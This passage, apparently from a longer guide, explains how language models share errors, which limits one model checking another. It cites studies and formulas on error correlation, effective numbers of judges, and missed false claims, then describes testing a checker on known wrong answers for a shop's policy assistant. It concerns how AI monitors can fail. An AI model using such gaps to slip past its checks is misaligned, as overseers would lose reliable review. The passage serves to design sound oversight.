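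Another model is the most convenient of these, and Tan's results are encouraging. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan's team therefore had a second model read the first one's answers and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Adding this classifier raised the AUC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The first model can be a closed commercial one, since the new classifier needs only its answers, but the second must have public weights.

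*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is less favourable. It found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do this more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This is consistent with Tan's 9.6%, which also counts the questions that the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions also inflate agreement, because if there are three wrong options, two models that both guess wrong will pick the same one a third of the time.

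Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. In about half of those unanimous mistakes, the models saw a contradiction where there was none, a shared bias that voting can't remove.

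For one model checking another, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a model and a second model that checks it each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims, so the checker misses 20% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, and the checker misses 44%. A checker with a correlation of 0.2 would miss 36%, and one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.3, would miss 28%.

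A checker's accuracy should count for more than whether it comes from a different developer, the criterion commonly recommended. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that, with one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

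Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. If two models both answer yes when asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. The shop could likewise ask whether its policy allows a certain return and, separately, whether its policy forbids it. But this check misses errors that are consistent. Two models that have learned the 60-day limit will both wrongly answer that the policy allows the return of an opened lamp after 45 days and does not forbid it.

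Before relying on a second model to check the assistant's answers, the shop can test it on known mistakes. The tester can take these from the questions about different delivery dates, because the written policy determines the correct answer to each one. The tester collects the wrong answers that the assistant gives on every run, mixes them with correct ones, and counts how many of each the second model accepts. If the second model accepts most of the wrong ones, it has the same weakness as the assistant, even if it scores well on ordinary questions.
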